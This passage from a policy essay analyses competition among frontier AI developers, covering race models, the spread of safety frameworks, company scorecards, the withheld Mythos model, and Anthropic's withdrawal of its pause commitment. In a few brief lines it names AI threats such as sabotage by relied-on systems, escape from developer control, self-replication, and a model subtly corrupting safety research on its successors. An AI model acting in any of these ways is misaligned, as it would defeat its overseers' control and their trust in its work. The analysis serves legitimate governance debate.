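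These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the competition so that three laboratories would race at that speed. Gan also assumed that the laboratories were equally careful. Still, the calculation shows that an extra competitor can shorten the time available even if the technology would certainly have arrived without that competitor.

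Gan also considers a case in which one of the three laboratories almost stops its work on capabilities. The other two reduce the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. Most of this reduction comes from removing the danger of the restrained laboratory's own systems. A rule that held all three to the same low level would reduce the risk to 6%, so restraint by one achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would.

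Another of Gan's results is relevant to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work. If every laboratory immediately shared all its findings on capabilities, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. Real publication falls short of this because laboratories release findings late and withhold some.

### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can each see what the other has done and can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment.

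In the model, knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only if the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* as its own capability rises and fall at rate *β* as its rival's capability rises.

The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a single rate of disaster that summarizes how dangerous it would be for both firms to race. Suppose *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1.

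- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), here 0.5, racing is an equilibrium, and lasting joint restraint is not.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, here 1, restraint is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not.
- Between the two, either can be an equilibrium.

In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and the firm slightly in the lead is deciding whether to slow down. If its rival will race regardless, the leader should race, because racing is worth 0.3448 per unit of current profit and slowing is worth 0.3396. If the rival will stop at the safe level once it has caught up, the leader should slow down. Both firms would earn more if they both held back, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

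In the middle range, whether rivals would race depends partly on what they expect a company to do, so that company can't treat "they would do it anyway" as a fixed fact. But the result holds only if both firms understand the danger and take it equally seriously. A rival that thought the risk was tiny would race, and Carlsmith saw some of the other developers this way.

Knowledge of rivals' progress also has the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. When firms can respond to each other, each holds back partly because it knows the other would notice if it sped up and would start racing too. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's new models only after a delay, when the rival deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead in secret, and in the middle range firms stop holding back once the delay is long enough.

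They suggest that placing outside evaluators in each company could shorten the delay by revealing progress before deployment. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators. But its pause on the general release of new models could lengthen the time before rivals see what it has built, unless the evaluators report how capable its internal models are.

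## Does one careful developer raise standards at the others?

Rivals that can watch each other can copy precautions as well as products. Amodei's race to the top depends on this copying, which in the risk comparison makes *s*, the reduction in rivals' risk, greater than zero. A careful developer could influence its rivals in at least four ways.

| Channel | How it would work | What would count as evidence |
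|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Rivals adopt a practice after seeing it work | They adopt it soon afterwards, in a similar form, without a government asking them to |
| Customer demand | Buyers prefer the safer product | Buyers give safety as a reason for switching, and rivals respond |
| Staff | Skilled people choose the safer employer | A rival changes its practice after losing recruits over it |
| Law | Legislators turn a voluntary practice into a duty | The law resembles the practice, and rivals do more under it than before |

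The evidence that competition for staff raises standards is mostly Amodei's own account of what recruits told the companies they turned down. Testing that account would require a named company and a dated change of practice. Customers may even push standards down, since Amodei says competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. The effects of imitation and law are much better documented.

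### How safety frameworks spread

A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The governance researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's.

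The order of events is consistent with other developers imitating Anthropic, but Anthropic was not the only one pushing for safety policies. It credited the idea to METR (then called ARC Evals), which was recommending such policies to developers in general. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments in July 2023, and the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the next summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to write one.

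Anthropic gave other developers a text to adapt and showed that a company could publish a safety policy and still compete. Without Anthropic, evaluators and governments would probably still have got developers to adopt safety frameworks, though later and perhaps in vaguer terms.

Some companies did not follow Anthropic's example or keep their own promise to publish a safety framework. Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments. Two years later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no published framework from either.

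### From voluntary policy to law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice, whose safety chapter calls for a framework, is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Williams and Freund describe the companies' own frameworks as a foundation for the rules in all three places.

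The prospect of these rules seems to have prompted action by companies that already had Anthropic's example to follow. The Future of Life Institute reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines drew near. One of them was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is not generally seen as a follower of Anthropic.

Voluntary practice can also limit what legislators ask for. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with European rules and company policies by the think tank CSIS, the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A company that raises industry practice before legislators start drafting may therefore also raise what the law requires.

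The law also influences Anthropic's safety practices. In 2026 the company introduced regular Risk Reports, which explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. Williams and Freund welcome the reports and say no other frontier company does this in a structured way. They also note that the contents look broadly consistent with the reporting already expected under SB 53 and the European code, so some of Anthropic's apparent leadership may be compliance. Anthropic meets its legal duties with a separate, weaker document, so it could breach the RSP without breaking the law.

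### Scoring companies against their promises

Published frameworks and pledges reduce risk only if companies act on them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far sixteen companies had honoured the commitments they made from July 2023 onwards. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company using material it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

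The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score for this was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats, so by the end of 2024 no rival had visibly copied it.

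All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities help sell models. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, did not earn the point for reporting its model's limitations. This is a small piece of evidence that customers reward companies more for reporting capabilities than for being candid about limitations.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Members may have learned from each other, but companies that already took safety more seriously, or could afford more people to write about it, may also have been more likely to join.

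These scores measure what companies disclose, which can differ from what they do. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected. Most companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they had no models that produced either.

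The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgement. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The table gives the overall grades and the grades in two of the areas.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Overall grade, December 2025 |
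|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | D |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | Not graded |

If Anthropic were raising standards at the other companies, their grades should be rising. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, one got a higher grade in the later edition and four got lower ones. OpenAI's fall is marginal, because a C+ corresponds to 2.3 and the institute still calls its grade a C+ in one place. The institute also added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had changed nothing. The grades are therefore weak evidence that safety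 practices got worse, but they do not support the idea that the rest of the industry is catching up.

The reviewers are not neutral about AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. But the institute has no obvious motive to favour Anthropic, which it condemned in November for racing, so Anthropic's first place is fairly credible.

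The reviewers criticised even the leading companies' safety frameworks. Few companies attach numbers to the thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against its executives' wishes. Rivals have been more willing to copy the practice of publishing a framework than to let anyone enforce one.

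### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

Giving up sales is stronger evidence of a company's commitment to safety than publishing a policy. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals or hostile states could have used the same skill to break into computer systems.

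Anthropic instead offered the model to eleven launch partners, including its competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations.

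Anthropic's visible costs were up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The free use cost Anthropic less than the list price and introduced large customers to a product they would later pay for. Anthropic sacrificed more by giving up the sales a general release would have brought and, according to Amodei, part of its lead, though nobody outside the company can quantify either loss.

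OpenAI soon had a similar model, GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version in May. Recent testing suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that both models substantially exceeded its earlier trends for cyber tasks.

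OpenAI matched part of Anthropic's restraint by limiting its most permissive version to people it had checked. But offering defenders a less restricted version implies that other customers had a more restricted one. If so, OpenAI was selling a model nearly as strong as the one Anthropic was holding back. OpenAI seems to have copied the easier half of Anthropic's practice. It could also have been responding separately to the same danger, since a company with a model this good at hacking has its own reasons to check who uses it.

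Anthropic released a public version, Fable 5, on June 9. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes a product manager saying the company now had more confidence in its safeguards. Fable blocks high-risk requests about subjects such as biology and cybersecurity and passes most of them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the version without those restrictions, remained available only to vetted partners.

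Stratechery's commentary on the release, *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, expresses sympathy for cynics who think Anthropic frightens people for marketing, and notes that only two months separated "too dangerous" from a public launch. That is a short interval, but Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards, which it would first test on a weaker model. The June release followed that plan. Mythos is therefore decent evidence that Anthropic will delay a valuable product for about nine weeks, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if the safeguards took a year.

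After June, it becomes hard to tell whether developers are holding back voluntarily or complying with the government. Within days of Fable's release, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

Mythos may have had more influence on the government than on rivals. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after the April announcement, especially among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security. This supports Anthropic's old argument that convincing evidence of danger has to come from the largest models. But the shift owes less to Anthropic's carefulness than to the model's abilities, because a model that can break into every major operating system would alarm officials whoever built it. GPT-5.5 was only weeks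 behind, so officials would probably have been alarmed by the summer even without Mythos.

### Copying a retreat

Rivals that copy a careful company's promises may also copy its exceptions. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat from its pledge had undermined safety frameworks everywhere.

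The dates complicate this charge. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic did not drop its pause commitment until February 2026, so OpenAI cannot have been copying that decision.

OpenAI may have copied its clause from Anthropic. As Williams and Freund explain, the second version of Anthropic's RSP, from October 2024, already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's clause appeared six months later. But any company that fears a less careful rival could think of such a clause on its own.

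The clause is more dangerous when several companies have it, because a single careless developer can then free all the others from their promises at once. Each of them can truthfully say that it was only responding to another company.

Anthropic's current policy promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective than its own and it can match them at comparable cost. Williams and Freund think this commitment supports a race to the top and hope other companies will adopt it. But they worry that others will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own pledges without also adopting its Risk Reports.

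### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

Developers also lobby over the laws that grow out of their voluntary policies, and a company with a reputation for safety can push to strengthen or weaken those laws. Amodei said in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Congress in June 2026 not to block state AI rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk.

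Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and warn it of any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results.

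The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from laws like California's SB 53, where they help define which risks a developer must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft uses them to set out what the government would have to establish before it could stop a model. A threshold that makes sense for planning and reporting can be very high for an emergency power, and the word "imminent" raises it further. If a model subtly corrupted the safety research on its successors, the harm might not look imminent until it was too late to prevent.

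In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and that it would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is under existing law. He thought it could also use up a rare chance to pass something stronger. Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others, but not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Bullock, who supports federal rules, called Obernolte and Trahan's Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would also override state law.

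In its defence, Anthropic said it had openly advocated these proposals since June. Mandatory outside evaluation would go beyond what most developers now accept. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high bar for blocking models, because the Commerce Department had suspended one of its own four months earlier.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the bill and that Anthropic promised changes within days. This was a kind of accountability, but it happened only because the bill leaked.

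Anthropic may also have delayed a Senate bill on advanced AI. Newsquawk (2026), relaying unnamed sources from the news outlet Punchbowl, reported that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. It is unclear from the report whether Anthropic wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker. If it wanted stronger rules, the delay would be an example of the influence Amodei hoped a frontier company would have. If it wanted weaker ones, its reputation for safety would have made its objections more damaging than the same objections from a company without that reputation.

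## Competition and Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. This promise was central to its framework, which other developers copied. Anthropic never had to pause before it withdrew the promise in February 2026, and it gave its rivals' likely behaviour as a main reason for withdrawing it.

### How the 2023 policy worked

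The first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

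Anthropic had to have strong security against theft in place before it trained a level 3 model. Before anyone used the model, expert testers had to try hard to get catastrophic help from it and fail. The procedure went as follows:

1. Test for the next level's dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever the computation behind a model, adjusted for better methods, had grown fourfold.
2. Set the tests to trigger early, with roughly a sixfold margin of computation before the real danger.
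3. If a test triggered and the security measures were ready, turn them on and continue.
4. If they were not ready, pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious.
5. If the danger was real, resume only once the measures were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, lock it down and consider deleting it.

Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with the safeguards for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's call for such policies, described the pause commitment as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally.

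Anthropic had already said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the existing risk when it judged how much danger a model added, because that could start a "race to the bottom". If those companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but even then it would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

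The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Anthropic expected most amendments to be incremental.

### Looser terms before 2026

Anthropic loosened several of these terms over the next two years, and recorded the changes in the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0:

- In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin. Early signs of self-replication now led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.
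- In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below.
- In May 2025 it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state, from stealing a model.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change. It argued, for example, that terrorists were more likely to get dangerous help with biology by jailbreaking a public model than by stealing one. But it narrowed the security standard the same month it first applied level 3 safeguards to a model. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

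Anthropic also reported breaching its own rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the added risk to be minimal.

The October 2024 version also replaced the rogue-state exception with the much broader clause about rivals described in the previous section. If Anthropic used that clause to lower its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

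Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", though it had not yet defined those for level 4. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that by then he had been pushing for three months to abandon this approach.

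### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and with it the promise to pause. It also stopped specifying safeguards for future safety levels. It replaced these with two lists: measures it plans to take whatever other companies do, and measures it thinks the whole industry should take but which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

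| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its level 3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that neither users nor thieves become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help for expert teams to make new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument to a higher standard, probably with security against state-level thieves |
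| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit such sabotage |
| AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research | Security research, full logs of AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and an externally reviewed report | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

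Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage but does not guarantee it. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in reducing risk.

The change did not lower any safeguard already in place. Williams and Freund describe it as a new starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if rivals did less, but now starts from a lower one that it will raise if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

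To make up for the loss of the pause commitment, Anthropic says it will publish more information. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals on which the company will publicly grade itself, though they are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, Anthropic will also publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly more danger. If it thinks a model is dangerous in absolute terms, it must say so even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If it goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger from rivals' models, the board and the LTBT must both approve the report.

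An outside organisation must review a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much from the public version that readers could not judge the risk. The threshold for "highly capable" was AI that could achieve two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. Anthropic said it hoped to have reports reviewed before models reached that threshold and was already running trials.

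### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it has lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

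Neither promise covers the situation Anthropic says it fears, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. If Anthropic led by only months, the first promise would often not apply, because a competitor would be about to build a similar model. The second doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The old policy kept the promise to pause in force when the company knew too little about its rivals, but the new one does not. Karnofsky thinks "both the downsides and upsides of this content are pretty low".

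Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. In April 2026, it made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and by July it said it "would strongly consider" doing so. Version 3.2 let the LTBT request an outside review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model now reaches it if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

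The threshold for automated research has been harder to settle. Version 3.1 specified that a model reaches it when AI's overall abilities, not researchers' productivity, are improving at twice the normal rate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, gives an example: if better methods and more chips normally make training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain. A model also reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

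But version 3.4 also specifies that the threshold is not met if AI tools are only sustaining a pace that would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway acceleration. Still, both promises to delay and the requirement for outside review depend on this threshold, and Anthropic was redefining the threshold in the same year it warned investors that it might "imminently" reach it.

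### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The headline linked the change to the Pentagon's threats against the company that week, but Karnofsky had been working on the change for a year. Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar view, suggesting that no company could slow down without help from regulators.

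The claim about pace depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals. In Gan's model of three equally careful laboratories, the risk fell when one almost stopped, partly because the other two slowed down. The claim holds only if Anthropic's rivals are careless enough, and slow down little enough in response, for the risk to rise instead. Karnofsky believes some rivals would treat a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

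He also argues that a pause would not persuade anyone. Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that its newest model was safe. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it could not show that the risk was high either. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be crying wolf. This is a serious objection to using a pause as an alarm, but the 2023 policy also had a more basic purpose. It was meant to keep Anthropic from building something dangerous while it was unsure, so its tests were meant to trigger before anyone had proof.

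Some of the later safeguards may also have been impossible to put in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that within two years its models would cross the thresholds that required safeguards against state-backed attackers. He thought Anthropic could then have met its obligations only by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting its models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

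Karnofsky's most revealing reason is the pressure on the staff who assess the risks. If they found that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not, though he does not think they made unreasonable calls. Anthropic reduced this pressure by removing the consequence, but a company could also reduce it by letting outsiders decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

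Both Anthropic and Karnofsky think the old policy did some good. It led the company to build much better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities. Karnofsky says the main pressure came from a public goal that leaders supported, and he expects the Roadmap to work the same way. This is plausible, since Anthropic never had to pause, but it could also build the filters at reasonable cost.

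### The critics' reply

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that commitments exist so that people can rely on them when conditions are unfavourable. A promise to stop if safeguards are not ready has little effect when they are ready. Anthropic kept its promise through level 3, which it could afford, and withdrew it before level 4, which it expected to be far more expensive.

Competition was also foreseeable. In 2023 ChatGPT had already set off a race, and Anthropic had rejected rivals' behaviour as an excuse in the policy itself. A week after Anthropic published it, the evaluators at METR, who had worked on the idea with Karnofsky, suggested that developers leave themselves room to continue if cautious companies slowed down while others rushed ahead, provided they openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic could have included such a clause from the start,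 but its promise would then have impressed people less.

Anthropic employees made the promise sound even stronger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, telling a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the sceptic had evidently not read them. Hubinger maintains that he was describing the conditions and did not mean that Anthropic would never change them.

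Drake Thomas, another employee, supports the new policy but concedes that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments". He says he was among those who showed poor judgement. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. These admissions are more credible because both men were defending the change.

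Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks that Anthropic used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were considering stricter ones. Thomas agrees that the promise played some role in recruitment but disputes the claim about regulation, because he understood the voluntary policy as a trial run for law.

### Was the promise broken?

The answer depends on which promise people mean. If they mean the promise not to train or release a model without the safeguards Anthropic's policy required at the time, the record above contains only minor lapses in testing. Anthropic also revised the policy under its own rules, in the sense that it had always reserved the right to amend it, as Mowshowitz accepts, and announced this change before it needed to use it.

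But it had also promised the public not to build past the point where it could keep its models safe, and it broke that promise. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an emergency involving a rogue state, and the broader 2024 clause applied only if a rival was passing a threshold, or about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic invoked neither exception. It used its general power to amend the policy and removed the obligation, in response to a situation that looked likely but, by its own account, had not yet arisen.

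Someone can hold this view and still think the change was right. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also said people who break promises should be held to account. Williams and Freund, who had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, prefer an honest withdrawal to a promise the company would not have kept.

Mowshowitz has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on November 30 is the first that could plausibly qualify, but by early December it had lasted less than a week.

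### OpenAI's computing pledge

OpenAI made its best-known promise of this period in July 2023, when it announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

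Most of these accounts come from people who were unhappy with the company, some of them anonymous. But the accounts are consistent with each other, and OpenAI had not announced a schedule or method of accounting that would let outsiders check them. The pledge should also have become easier to keep each year, because 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 was a shrinking share of what it later bought. Anthropic openly withdrew its promise and explained why, whereas OpenAI, if the former staff are right, left its pledge in place without fulfilling it.

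OpenAI's 2025 clause on competitors lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The clause has firmer conditions than Anthropic's 2024 clause. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Two months before OpenAI's clause, Google DeepMind had written that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. By early 2026, all three companies had made at least some of their promises depend on what competitors did, and each would judge for itself whether the condition was met.

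### Promises that could survive a race

A company that can rewrite a promise will tend to keep it only while keeping it hurts the company less than rewriting it would. As rivals advance, a pause loses the company more customers, staff and influence. Rewriting the promise may also become less damaging, because other companies have already loosened theirs and fewer people think a pause is reasonable. The damage to Anthropic from rewriting its promise seems to have been modest. It lost the trust of some safety advocates, but investors valued it at $1.5 trillion nine months later.

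A promise to pause that depends on rivals' conduct is easier to keep, because the company doesn't have to stop alone. For this to work, the promise should name the relevant rivals, define adequate safeguards, and let someone outside the company decide whether the rivals have those safeguards. Karnofsky objects that developers know little about each other's precautions and even less about models still in training. Outside evaluators working inside several companies could supply some of that information. Until they do, it matters whether the promise stays in force or lapses when the evidence about rivals is unclear.

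A conditional promise still fails if one rival never cooperates. A developer can therefore also promise to use part of its lead to work on safeguards, whatever its rivals do. If it was three months ahead, for instance, it could commit two of those months to this work. The nine-week delay of Mythos suggests that Anthropic can withstand a delay of about this length. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before the company releases any model above a certain level of capability.

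Anthropic could also make its promises harder to rewrite. It currently has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect. Thomas says staff could discuss something like the 2026 version from January 2025 and had wide access to similar drafts for at least three months before it appeared, while the public could see only the old promise. A rule that any loosening takes effect six months after publication would give employees, customers and legislators time to respond. Anthropic could also require the LTBT's consent for such changes, since the board now only has to consult it.

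Karnofsky expected regulators to conclude from the new policy either that companies' statements about safety are just talk or that "we can't leave this up to the companies". He thought both were partly true. Williams and Freund conclude that if Anthropic believes competition prevents it from keeping such promises on its own, it should push harder for laws that would bind everyone.

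## Investors, staff and mission directors at Ben and Jerry's, DeepMind and OpenAI

A company can rewrite its own safety policy more easily than it can take back a power it has given to someone else. A few firms have therefore put people in charge of a mission and let them choose their own successors, so that investors cannot simply replace them. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call these people "mission guardians" if they can also override investors to protect the mission.

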